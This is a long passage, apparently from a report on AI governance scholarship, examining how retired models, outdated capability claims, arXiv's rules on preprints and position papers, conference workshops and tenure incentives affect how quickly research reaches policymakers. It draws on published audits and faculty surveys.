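An official who doubts an old result could ask someone to rerun the test, but the model may no longer be available, because developers regularly retire commercial models by withdrawing access to them. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined how often this affects medical research. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for articles published from 2022 onwards, used an AI model to identify the systems named in the abstracts, and looked up the actual or planned retirement dates of the 50 most common.

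The 5,242 papers contained 8,931 mentions of models. About 42 percent of the mentions were of a model that the developer had already retired when the paper appeared (2.9 percent) or was due to retire within two years. Counting only models with a retirement date, a reader had on average about a year and a half to repeat the work.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. About 12 percent of mentions were of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so researchers can still repeat tests on them years later.

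These figures come from abstracts, which often omit the exact model version, and the retirement dates may change. Retiring a model doesn't invalidate studies of it, but a government that wants to verify a surprising result before acting on it has limited time to do so while the model is available. A long peer review uses up part of that time before most officials have seen the paper.

### How an old test can mislead an official

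Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical medical study whose result becomes a misleading headline. A similar process might affect a government decision.

1. A hospital team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on written patient cases, although stronger models are available. The model answers each case without extended reasoning or web search.
2. It makes many mistakes. The paper gives neither the exact version nor the settings, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.
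3. The paper spends a year in review. In the meantime, developers release models that reason through a case and look up the medical literature.
4. A newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and an adviser repeats the sentence in a memo to the health minister.
5. The minister decides that rules on AI diagnosis can wait, since no sensible patient would rely on it. Many patients are already using the newer models.

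The team's measurements are correct, and a minister who reads only the memo has no reason to doubt it. The mistake arises because each person in the chain passes on a broader claim than the test supports, and because the technology changes in the meantime.

An old test can also lead to excessive caution. A minister might ban a useful system because of errors that newer models make less often. Iacono cites OpenAI's own comparison, in which GPT-5 made about 45 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on web-search questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent. The two tests used different set-ups, so the newer model may not account for the whole improvement, but an official who relied on the older figure would badly underestimate what AI could do for programmers and hackers.

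Nobody has shown that this chain of events has led to a bad AI policy. Gringras and Salahshoor did not follow any paper from its abstract to a news story or a government decision. The evidence that research reaches regulators is better. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on AI to US federal agencies and found that the cited research was split nearly evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles. They did not check the age of the models tested in that research.

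Much of the problem would be easy to fix. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to require papers to state the exact model version, whether the paper is about the frontier or a particular class of model, and whether the reasoning mode was on. They estimate that this would take about two sentences. Referees can ask for these details, and for a narrower abstract, without asking for new experiments, so peer review could help even if it remains slow.

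### Why researchers test older models

None of the three audits shows why authors chose the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor list publication delay, cost and access as possible reasons but did not try to measure how much each contributes. Newer models often cost more to run, and unequal access to models and computing power may matter as much as review time. A team that has tested a thousand cases on one model may also be reluctant to start again when a better one appears.

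A further audit, of medical research only, did try to separate researchers' choice of model from the time their studies took. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 PubMed records. On average, the newest model named in a study had been out for about four months when the study was published in early 2023, and for about 18 months in spring 2026. Randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and are usually the most rigorous medical studies, tested models that were more than a year older than those in other studies.

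Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of model. They found that 62 percent of the randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, the trials were no further behind than other studies.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Only 22 trials had tested a model family that was still receiving updates. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to finish would count as a study of a discontinued family because it was slow. The method also treats a study that names only "GPT-4" as having used the latest version at publication, which hides some of the delay. Choice and delay are both plausible causes, and this comparison can't fully separate them.

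Researchers may also be slow to adopt new models, even when journals publish quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks the use of 62 models as research tools across more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use peaked about four years after release for models released in 2019, and about 18 months after release for those released in 2023. The cause is unclear, and the counts go by year of publication, so they include time in review. Still, a peak at 18 months means that many researchers were using a model well after competitors' models had overtaken it.

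### Which governance claims go out of date

Few governance papers test a model, so the gaps above can't be applied directly to them. A legal article on inspection powers, for example, has no tested model with an ECI score. Technical AI governance papers are more like the audited studies, especially when they test a method of evaluating or monitoring a particular model. Computer scientists often write these papers and post them as preprints, so the gap for these papers may be closer to the 2.91 points for arXiv papers than to the 12.63 for journals, though nobody has measured it.

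Governance papers rely on claims about what models can do, and those claims age quickly. Iacono's proposed classification puts current rankings and statements that AI can or can't perform a task in the group most sensitive to new model releases. Findings about people and institutions usually last longer. The classification is an untested reporting aid, but it fits how governance documents have aged.

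One example is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote at Governor Newsom's request. Published on 17 June 2025, it lists eight notable frontier models as of March 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-3. According to Wolfrath and colleagues, Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, and xAI retired Grok-3 in May. The list was therefore out of date as a guide to the frontier within a year of publication.

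The report's institutional advice has aged much better. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and independent checks on companies' safety claims. They draw partly on the history of consumer products and energy, and their argument doesn't depend on how well Grok-3 writes code. They also point out that existing regulators may have the authority to deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal, which will hold until a legislature or a court changes those regulators' powers.

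Claims about legal authority can also become outdated, sometimes overnight, as those about Executive Order 14110 did when President Trump revoked it. But a revocation has a date and a public record, so a careful reader can discover it in minutes. No one issues a notice when a claim about what AI can't do becomes false, so readers have to find a newer test, and they may have no reason to look for one.

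Some claims combine the two kinds. A law might apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The principle that the strictest duties should fall on the most capable models may last for decades, but the threshold may become a poor guide to capability within a few years. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to make it possible to update the threshold and, if necessary, to replace computing power as the measure.

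An author who expects a long review can separate these claims in the manuscript. The political scientist with a paper on inspecting AI companies could base the main argument on legal powers and the record of inspection in other industries, and put the evidence about current models in a separate section marked with its date. During revision, the author could replace that section, or follow Iacono's suggestion and rerun a small set of the most informative cases on a newer model. More of the paper would then still be true when it was accepted, though it wouldn't be accepted any sooner.

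## Preprints, position papers and workshops as faster outlets

A professor who doesn't want to wait a year for a journal can post the paper as a preprint before submitting it, and readers can normally download it within days. On arXiv, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check that a submission fits the server's subjects, meets basic scholarly standards and contains original research, but they don't referee it or give the author feedback. Legal scholars and social scientists more often post on SSRN, which covers their fields more fully.

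If the political scientist in the earlier worked example had posted the finished manuscript as a preprint on the day a policy window opened, officials could have read it before the window closed in at least nine of the ten cases in the table of decisions. The likely exception is the three-day decision on Anthropic's Fable. Even with enough time, officials might not have found the paper or trusted it.

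### Preprints in AI policy research

Scholars who write about AI policy now cite preprints routinely. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, searched Web of Science, a database of mainly peer-reviewed publications, for papers from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy". They counted how many papers from the United States, Europe and South Korea, respectively, cited at least one arXiv preprint.

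Share of papers citing at least one arXiv preprint, in percent:

| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 2017 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 12.5 |
| 2019 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| 2020 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| 2021 | 43.6 | 31.3 | 41.3 |
| 2022 | 45.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| 2023 | 50.4 | 40.9 | 44.9 |
| 2024 | 37.8 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

The shares come from the study's yearly counts, which sometimes don't match its text. For Europe in 2024, for example, the text gives 48.1 percent, but 633 of 1,647 papers is 38.4 percent.

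Suh and colleagues link the rise in the share of papers citing preprints to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but their figures fit this explanation poorly. The American share rose most in 2018, by 23 points, before the pandemic, and then fell in 2020. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share rose in all three regions in 2023 but fell in all three in 2024. The American share fell in 2024 because the number of papers citing preprints grew only from 545 to 580, while the total grew from 1,082 to 1,535. AI policy may have attracted newcomers from fields that seldom use arXiv, though nobody has tested this. The study contains no statistical tests, and its South Korean figure for 2018 rests on four papers.

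Research on science as a whole also gives little support to the pandemic explanation. In *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, Miura and Sakata (2026) linked six large preprint servers to a database of journal references to study citations from long-established journals. Nearly one in five articles cited a preprint at the peak in 2021, but growth in such citations slowed during the pandemic. The AI policy papers were well above that level that year, which is unsurprising because the field draws on computer science.

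The search terms may exaggerate the difference. In machine learning, "policy" also means the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so a search for "AI" and "policy" probably catches technical papers about robots and game-playing programs. Those papers cite arXiv constantly, and the study does not filter them out. A reference to arXiv may also point to the free copy of an article that a journal has already published.

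Even a perfect count of this kind would show only what scholars cite in scholarly work, and Suh and colleagues say they did not examine government publications. The European rise from about 5 to about 40 percent is good evidence that academics accept one another's preprints as sources, but it does not show whether ministers' advisers read them.

The public comments that Tran and colleagues collected come closer to government, because people wrote them to persuade regulators. Preprints made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles in those comments, counting a paper as a preprint if it had no peer-reviewed version when the comment was submitted. The share ranged from 26.4 percent for trade associations and coalitions to 51 percent for civil society groups. After adjusting for the length of comments and for organisations that sent several, the researchers found no clear difference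 between types of commenter. They suggest that preprints are popular partly because anyone can read them, while some journal articles require a subscription.

### Checking and crowding

The comments cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the other 520 may have been too recent, and some authors never submit a preprint anywhere, so the number is weak evidence about their quality. When officials read the comments, nobody could tell which preprints would later pass review. Ignoring all of them would have excluded the 401 that did, while trusting all of them would have meant relying on the 520 that had not.

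The lack of peer review matters more for some papers than for others. A reader with legal training can check an argument about inspection powers against the statute. A claim that a new monitoring method catches 95 percent of dangerous requests is much harder to check, and a referee might at least have asked for the missing details. Officials therefore most need an outside opinion on technical AI governance, where preprints are most common.

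Preprints also compete for readers. Economists met this problem early because they have circulated working papers for decades while waiting for slow journals. In *Congestion on the Information Superhighway* (2021), Lusher, Yang and Carrell studied the National Bureau of Economic Research, which sends out its affiliates' working papers in weekly batches. They found that papers released in crowded weeks got fewer views and downloads and less media attention than papers released in quiet ones. Authors have little control over how many colleagues finish in the same week, so the crowding itself is a reasonable explanation.

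The bureau's series is a favourable case, because it publishes only selected economists and its subscribers know it well. arXiv is open to far more authors and is far more crowded. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Most of these papers have nothing to do with governance, so the effect on any single governance paper is unknown. But in so crowded an outlet, a professor without a following, a press office or a contact in government can post a good paper that no official ever sees.

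AI tools may explain part of the growth. Contaldi (2026) fitted a trend to three decades of arXiv submissions, which had grown by about 9 percent a year, and found two recent breaks. The first, in mid-2022, came from the expansion of AI research. The second, between December 2025 and February 2026, followed the release of models that can work for long periods on their own. This second break was largest in mathematics, where submissions doubled within a year, and absent from the AI categories. Its timing suggests that the new models contributed but doesn't establish that they did. Contaldi had an AI model carry out the analysis and write the first draft.

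arXiv has responded with penalties and quotas. Authors who post unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if the evidence is beyond dispute, such as references to papers that don't exist. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a new record of 42,152 submissions in the first month under the limit. That was only 4 percent more than in September, and October is a day longer, so the cap may have slowed the growth without reversing it.

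Political scientists write far fewer than two papers a month, so few governance scholars will notice the quota. An earlier arXiv rule affects them much more.

### arXiv's rule on review articles and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for a view or a course of action rather than mainly reporting new results. Computer science is the most obvious part of arXiv for a paper on AI governance. Authors must include proof of peer review, or arXiv will probably reject the paper.

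arXiv gave volume as the reason. In the notice, which 404 Media quotes, it said that generative AI had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results, and that computer science was the worst affected. It also presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, call it a change in all but name, and their data support them. They used an AI model to classify a large sample of computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract, after testing it against papers they had labelled by hand. In arXiv's Computers and Society section, 49.2 percent were reviews, surveys or position papers. The server could hardly have been enforcing a rule against them.

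The shares in other fields were much lower, at 23.4 percent in software engineering, the next highest, and 2.4 percent in computer vision. Computer scientists would naturally file papers on AI regulation under Computers and Society, so the rule affects governance more than almost any other subject in computing. Elazar and Antoniak warn that the section could lose half its papers. That is best read as an upper limit, since some of those papers had already passed peer review or would pass it later, and arXiv would then accept them.

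Elazar and Antoniak also tested arXiv's reasoning. By their main estimate, AI had generated 21.4 percent of review papers in computer science and 14 percent of other papers, so reviews were more likely to be AI-generated, as arXiv had implied. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and the AI-generated ones outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one, so a rule against reviews leaves most AI-generated papers untouched.

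One of the two detectors that Elazar and Antoniak used wrongly flagged 13.1 percent of review papers from before ChatGPT, and they had to correct for this. The other flagged none of those early papers and found an even steeper rise, to 43.3 percent of reviews in 2025. arXiv can also defend the rule without relying on these counts. Its volunteers have limited time, and judging whether a survey adds anything may take longer than judging whether an experiment does.

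The rule seems to remain in force, since arXiv did not withdraw it in any of its announcements between July and October 2026. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* also lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research, workshop summaries and very short work among the things it typically doesn't accept. A policy memo would fit at least one of these descriptions. A scholar could submit to another arXiv category, but moderators can reclassify the submission as computer science.

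Authors can still post elsewhere. Stanford Libraries invites the university's authors to put review and position papers in its repository, where each paper immediately receives a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. SSRN remains open to lawyers and social scientists, and a think tank can publish a report on its own website. These outlets are all as fast as arXiv, but authors lose readers because machine-learning researchers follow arXiv daily and few of them browse university repositories.

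The rule also sends authors back to the review queue that preprints let them avoid, when reviewers are scarce. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, guarantees a review only to submissions whose authors supply a qualified reviewer or chair. The rest enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. A lawyer and a political scientist with no record in the field could therefore be unable to get the review they need to post on arXiv. Few governance papers go to conferences on language processing, but ICLR also limits submissions without a qualified reviewer.

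It is too early to say whether restrictions of this kind work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found strong evidence that AI is increasing paper production and the pressure on reviewers, but much less evidence on how authors adapt once a server or conference changes its rules.

### Position-paper tracks

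Two of the largest machine-learning conferences now review position papers, which argue for a view, alongside papers that report results. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a track for them in 2024, and NeurIPS did so in 2025. Reviewers assess whether the argument is well supported and worth debating, and they need not agree with it. Titles of ICML position papers begin with the word "Position" so readers can identify them.

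In these tracks, the lack of a new method is no longer a reason to reject a governance paper. The author gets a peer-reviewed paper at a leading conference, and acceptance should also satisfy arXiv's rule.

Position-paper tracks do little for speed because they follow roughly the same calendar as the main conference. NeurIPS took 141 days from deadline to decision in 2026. Five of the ten policy windows were longer than that, but an author would have had the full window only if the conference deadline fell on the day it opened. Each conference has one deadline a year, so someone who starts writing when a government announces a consultation will usually have to wait months for the next one.

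Before October 2025, conference timing mattered less because researchers could post a paper on arXiv the day they submitted it. Computer scientists can still do that with experimental results, but they now have to wait for the conference's decision on a position paper or post it elsewhere. The faster route is therefore closed for the kind of paper that gives governments advice.

### Workshops on technical governance

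A conference workshop is normally a one-day meeting attached to a larger event, with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. Two series are directly relevant to AI governance. The Regulatable ML workshops, held at NeurIPS from 2023, cover the gap between what laws require of machine-learning systems, such as explanations or privacy, and what current techniques can provide. The Technical AI Governance workshop first met at ICML in Vancouver in July 2025.

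Workshops usually decide on submissions in about a month, since the papers are often short and the reviews light. Most are also non-archival, so acceptance doesn't count as formal publication and the author can later submit the same work to a conference or journal. This is a considerable advantage for someone on a tenure clock, because publishing an idea in an archival workshop might prevent them from publishing it in a journal.

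However, workshop review carries little weight outside the workshop. arXiv generally doesn't regard it as sufficient for a review article or position paper, so it may reject one that a workshop has accepted. Workshop papers with new results don't face this obstacle. arXiv, like political science journals, therefore gives governance scholars an incentive to add an experiment or a dataset to a paper whose main value is its argument.

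A workshop's usefulness to a government depends on its date. The first Regulatable ML workshop met in mid-December 2023, less than a week before NIST opened its comment period on AI safety and security. Its authors then had 43 days to submit papers they had already finished and discussed. The Technical AI Governance workshop met in mid-July 2025, about a week after the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so discussion there came too late to change the text. California's SB 53 was still before the legislature, though, and its sponsors could in principle have used what they heard. Organisers set these dates long in advance to suit the host conference, so they match policy windows only by chance.

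At a workshop, the political scientist with a paper on inspections could also present it to the people who build evaluation methods and learn in an afternoon that a proposed test is impossible or already exists. A journal referee from political science would probably not know this. Such exchanges resemble the softening that Kingdon described, and may matter more in the long run than getting a decision a month or two sooner.

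### One paper from preprint to journal

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, followed a common publication route and was one of the papers that helped to define the subject. It sorts the technical work that governance needs by task, such as assessing a system, verifying a claim about it or securing it against theft, and by target, from data and computing power to finished models and their use. It lists unanswered questions under each combination.

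The paper appeared on arXiv in July 2024 and, after peer review, in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025. The journal accepts submissions all year, and its main criteria are whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested.

The preprint was public at least two months before the first plenary on the EU's Code of Practice, held on 30 September 2024, so those drafting the code could use the paper from the start. Had the team waited for the journal, the paper would have come out when the drafting was well under way. These dates do not show that the drafters read it.

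The same team would have had more trouble posting the paper on arXiv a little over a year later. Because it surveys existing research and proposes questions for the future, arXiv's moderators would probably have classed it as a review and asked for proof of peer review. The team could have used a university repository or a think tank's website instead, but fewer machine-learning readers would have seen it there. The main way onto arXiv would have been through a journal with rolling submissions, which would have delayed posting until the paper was accepted.

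Few papers have this one's advantages. It had a large group of authors from several institutions, many of whom were known in the field, and it appeared in a journal that welcomes surveys. An assistant professor of political science working alone would have had to find a disciplinary journal willing to publish a list of open questions.

### Credit in different departments

Some departments may treat a workshop paper as an asset and others as a distraction. Computer science is the most receptive, since preprints and workshop papers fit the "early dissemination" that the Computing Research Association wants committees to recognise. Even there, a position-track paper at ICML has an advantage because it appears in the conference's proceedings.

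Political science and economics give less credit for a non-archival workshop paper, because it is neither a journal article nor a book. Economists still circulate working papers, because colleagues expect to see them and may cite them for years, but the credit comes when a journal accepts the paper. Legal scholars routinely post drafts on SSRN while they look for a law review, and list the law review placement as the publication.

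Conference publications can also go unrecognized in other disciplines. A political scientist whose position paper gets into ICML has passed a demanding review by machine learning specialists, but the department may not know how demanding it was. The candidate would need to explain the position paper track in the tenure file or find an outside referee who can.

Authors outside computer science therefore still need a journal article in addition to any preprint or workshop paper. The political scientist can post the inspection paper on SSRN the week it is finished, present it at a workshop and submit it to a journal at the same time, provided the journal allows prior posting. But revising it for engineers in the summer and for political scientists in the autumn takes weeks without extending the tenure deadline, and only the autumn version is likely to help at the tenure review.

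## Surveys and tenure rules on the value of policy writing

The written tenure criteria at Pittsburgh, American University and North Texas show what three departments want from candidates. Researchers have also asked professors across the United States how much their universities value policy writing, interviewed people who run tenure reviews, and searched hundreds of tenure documents for mentions of public work.

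None of the surveys sampled AI governance scholars as a group. The main ones cover international relations, the part of political science that deals with politics across national borders. Some people who study AI treaties or export controls may have answered them, and the results probably apply fairly well to other political scientists who write about AI. The results are a poor guide for lawyers and computer scientists, who publish in different places and face different tenure committees.

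### What a policy report is worth

The most detailed figures come from the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary. In 2014 its researchers surveyed the 4,123 international relations scholars they had identified in the United States, and 1,620 (39 percent) responded. *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* (Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney, 2018) analyses two of the survey questions.

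The first question asked how the respondent's own institution valued seven kinds of publication at the time of the tenure decision, and the second asked how the discipline should value them. Both questions set the value of an article in a top peer-reviewed journal at 100, so a respondent who thought another kind of publication was worth half as much gave it 50.

| Publication | Value at own institution | Value it should have |
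|---|---|---|
| Article in a top peer-reviewed journal | 100 | 100 |
| Policy report | slightly over 50 | about 75 |
| Op-ed or magazine article | slightly over 25 | over 33 |

Respondents thought that universities undervalued policy reports for government agencies, international organisations or private foundations. They thought universities also undervalued academic writing such as book chapters, though to a lesser extent.

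Adding up scores on this scale doesn't show how committees decide. Two policy reports together score slightly higher than one top article, but a department like Pittsburgh's, which looks for six to eight peer-reviewed articles, is unlikely to accept them in place of an article. Respondents thought a blog post should count for 26, but Maliniak and colleagues write that most scholars would not vote for a candidate with four extra blog posts over one with an extra top article. The scores are more useful for comparing groups of respondents, or for comparing what respondents think happens with what they would prefer.

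Low credit for reports matters more because peer-reviewed articles, which earn high credit, seldom recommend policies. Fewer than 9 percent of 7,792 peer-reviewed articles in TRIP's database made an explicit policy recommendation, compared with 41 percent of 1,477 articles in the magazines Foreign Affairs and Foreign Policy. An official can still learn from an article without recommendations, but someone other than its author has to work out what it implies for the decision at hand.

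TRIP surveyed US scholars again in 2017 and 2022 to study teaching, research trends and views on foreign policy, according to its *Faculty Surveys*. That summary gives no newer figures for policy writing, and the 2014 figures predate almost all of the debate about frontier AI.

### Misperception or a rule nobody can change alone

On average, respondents wanted the discipline to give policy writing more credit than they thought their own institutions gave it. Maliniak and colleagues suggest that the apparent constraint at leading universities may be a "shared misperception". For example, most tenured members of a department might privately count a policy report as three-quarters of an article but believe that their colleagues count it as half. They would then warn junior colleagues against writing reports, expect outside referees to ignore such reports, and perhaps vote on tenure as if reports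 counted for half. Reports would keep their low value even though few of the voters agreed with it. If this happens, reform may be easier than it looks, because telling professors what their colleagues think would remove part of the obstacle.

The survey is weak evidence for this. Nobody asked respondents how they had voted in tenure cases, and Maliniak and colleagues warn that stated beliefs may not match behaviour. Also, one question was about the respondent's institution and the other was about the discipline. An institution's standards depend partly on outside referees, deans and university committees, so a professor could describe them accurately and still dislike them. About 58 percent of respondents were associate or full professors, most of whom would have had tenure, so many of the people who reported the low value help to set it.

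Another explanation is that professors understand the rules correctly but can't change them alone. The Volcker Alliance's *Tenure and Promotion at Schools of Public Affairs* (2017) gives this some support. In 2016 the Alliance, a US non-profit concerned with effective government, interviewed 34 deans and senior faculty at 33 schools that train people for public service. Of these, 27 were comfortable with the balance between research, teaching and service at their own school, but only ten thought the field as a whole had it right. One described a collective action problem, in which schools would have to change widely before any of them could change individually. Another doubted that their department could depart from the system without harming itself while everyone else kept to it.

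The two explanations call for different remedies. Publishing a survey might correct a misperception, but it would do little to reassure a department that fears losing standing if it moves first. Some respondents also wanted public affairs schools to put more emphasis on academic excellence, so dissatisfaction with the current balance doesn't always mean support for policy writing.

### Policy work without much credit

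Many scholars do policy work anyway. For *The Cult of the Relevant*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2023) contacted 5,251 international relations scholars in the United States in late 2019, and 971 answered at least one question. About 70 percent had worked for or with a government, think tank or similar organisation at some point, and 58 percent said they had taken part in policy activities at least several times a year over the previous five years.

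About 18 percent of the scholars contacted responded, and those who like policy work were more likely to do so. Hendrix and colleagues checked this by counting who had written for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog that the Washington Post hosted from 2013. About 21 percent of respondents had, compared with 12 percent of all the scholars contacted. When the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, the share with policy experience stayed at about 70 percent. The correction accounts only for enthusiasm that leads scholars to write for a blog, so the true share could still be somewhat lower.

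Hendrix and colleagues expected scholars to prefer activities that take little time and carry their names, and the answers largely fit:

- 69 percent had given interviews or appeared in the media
- 63 percent had written op-eds or blog posts
- 49 percent had done consulting that was not for publication or attribution
- 41 percent had written policy briefs
- 19 percent had held a full-time policy position

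The low credit for policy work may therefore affect its form more than its amount. A professor can sign a short public comment on a draft AI rule and list it on a CV. Six months of unpublished drafting for a regulator would probably influence the rule more, but a tenure committee would have little to read. The consulting figure is higher than this explanation predicts, and the researchers suggest pay may be one reason.

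Only 31 percent of respondents agreed that their university valued policy engagement in tenure and promotion decisions, and 44 percent disagreed. Sixty-three percent agreed that it should, and 16 percent disagreed. Seventy percent saw a professional benefit in policy work, but that benefit was better teaching and research, so a scholar could hold this view and still expect policy work to be no help at the tenure review.

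The 2014 and 2019 surveys aren't fully independent. Peterson and Tierney worked on both. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that wants universities to reward policy work, has funded TRIP since 2013 and also supported the 2019 survey. Nothing suggests that this distorted the answers, but similar results from an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

### Differences by rank and university

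Senior scholars do more policy work. In the 2019 survey, 74 percent of professors with named chairs took part in it at least several times a year, compared with 59 percent of other full professors, 57 percent of associate professors and 52 percent of assistant professors. The lower figure for assistant professors comes from the major research universities, since junior scholars at other institutions, including liberal arts colleges, took part about as often as their tenured colleagues.

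This fits the claim that tenure standards discourage junior researchers from policy work where those standards are most demanding, but it doesn't prove it. Officials may also prefer to invite people with established reputations, and research universities employ more of them. Most assistant professors still did some policy work, so any effect seems to reduce that work rather than prevent it.

Faculty at research universities may also want change the most. In the 2014 survey, they thought every kind of publication deserved more credit than it received. Scholars at other institutions reported higher values for every kind and saw little or no gap between current and proper credit. Assistant professors rated the current value of policy publications higher than tenured scholars did, although the two groups agreed about policy reports. Because tenured scholars vote on tenure, their lower estimates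 are probably the safer guide for a candidate.

People who consult regularly also rated the current value of policy writing higher than people who seldom do. They may know the rules better or want to believe that their own work counts. Scholars who described their research as applied did not rate the current value of policy writing higher than those who described theirs as basic, but they wanted it to count for more.

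### Policy schools, deans and committee members

A policy school is, to some extent, a better place for a scholar of AI governance than a political science department. Faculty at members of the Association of Professional Schools of International Affairs (APSIA), which prepare students for careers in government and international organisations, reported more credit for policy publications than other scholars at research universities did.

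But policy schools seem to add policy work to the usual requirements without relaxing them. *Policy School Deans Want It All* (Desch, Goldgeier and colleagues, 2022) compared the views of APSIA deans with those of chairs of the top 50 US political science departments. Both groups treated peer-reviewed work in leading journals and university presses as the core requirement for tenure. The deans also expected substantial engagement with policymakers and the public, though according to Hendrix and colleagues they give it less weight than publications when they assess candidates. An assistant professor at such a school might therefore have to write both a journal article on inspecting AI companies and a policy memo, with no extra time before the tenure decision.

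Deans and chairs know more than most professors about how tenure reviews end. So do many of the people the Volcker Alliance interviewed, because they had chaired tenure committees. When asked whether research for scholars and research for practitioners had equal opportunities for recognition, 31 of the 34 respondents said that research for scholars had the advantage, two said that recognition was equal and one was unsure.

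Nineteen respondents said that service either had very little effect on tenure or was a minimum requirement, with no credit for doing more. One told interviewers that "nobody ever got tenure because of an excellent service record". Some schools had started to consider media coverage or testimony to legislatures, but one respondent called this kind of impact "gravy" for a candidate whose research was already excellent.

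Respondents commonly gave junior colleagues the advice, widespread in the field, to build a conventional publication record first and do policy work later. *Why, and How, to Bridge the “Gap” Before Tenure* (Bertucci 2015) calls this advice sound given how tenure decisions work, but also presents policy engagement as a possible strategy for young scholars. The delay is a particular problem in AI governance, because governments wrote most of the existing rules on frontier AI between 2020 and 2026, a period as long as the six years a professor might wait.

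The Volcker Alliance also asked whether respondents would advise a junior professor to spend a year working in a public agency. Eighteen said they generally would, though only two without reservations. The answers depended strongly on whether the school could stop the tenure clock during that year.

| Can the school stop the clock? | Generally for the year | Generally against | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
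| Yes (23) | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| No (8) | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Uncertain (3) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are small, and schools that stop the tenure clock may be friendlier to public service in other ways. But the rule is easy to change, and it affects the kind of opportunity that a government AI institute might offer. One respondent warned that colleagues might still label the returning professor a practitioner.

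Many more, 30 of the 34, would advise doing research for an agency while staying at the university, provided that the work could lead to peer-reviewed publications. A political scientist could study inspection powers for a regulator, deliver a report within weeks and later turn the results into an article. The condition rules out much of the most urgent advice, such as a confidential assessment of a draft rule, because such work leaves nothing to publish.

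### Where tenure documents put public work

Written tenure rules, unlike surveys and interviews, don't depend on what people remember and choose to say. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) collected 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. They randomly sampled institutions of different types, then found the documents through web searches and more than 900 emails to faculty. Some documents applied to a whole university and others to one of 381 departments or similar units.

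The team used software to count the institutions that mentioned particular terms. It found that 87 percent of the universities used the word "community" and 75 percent the word "public", which made public work seem common. The researchers then counted the words that appeared within 15 words of each term. Near "public", "service" appeared 1,170 times and "research" 668 times. Near "community", "service" appeared 4,184 times and "research" 1,671 times, but "community" often meant other academics.

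These counts can't be used to predict how a committee would treat a policy report. "Public service" is a standard phrase, which raises the first count, and a document that lists research, teaching and service together puts all three words near each other. The examples are more informative. The economics department at the University of Utah calls service "of secondary importance". The psychology department at the University of Guelph in Ontario normally evaluates popular articles as service to the community, though candidates may also mention them as a way of sharing knowledge with the public.

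Together with the Volcker Alliance's interviews, these examples suggest why a policy memo counts for almost nothing toward tenure. The rules classify it as service, which is often a minimum standard that a candidate can meet by sitting on a university committee. Once the candidate has met that standard, further memos have no effect on the case, however useful they are to the officials who receive them.

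Some departments define scholarship in a way that helps policy authors. Geography and geology at the University of Southern Mississippi count applied research as scholarship if it results in, for example, a document for a funding agency that has passed rigorous review and offers a new approach to a problem. Under such a rule, a commissioned report on methods for testing AI models might qualify, but a two-page memo summarising existing knowledge would not.

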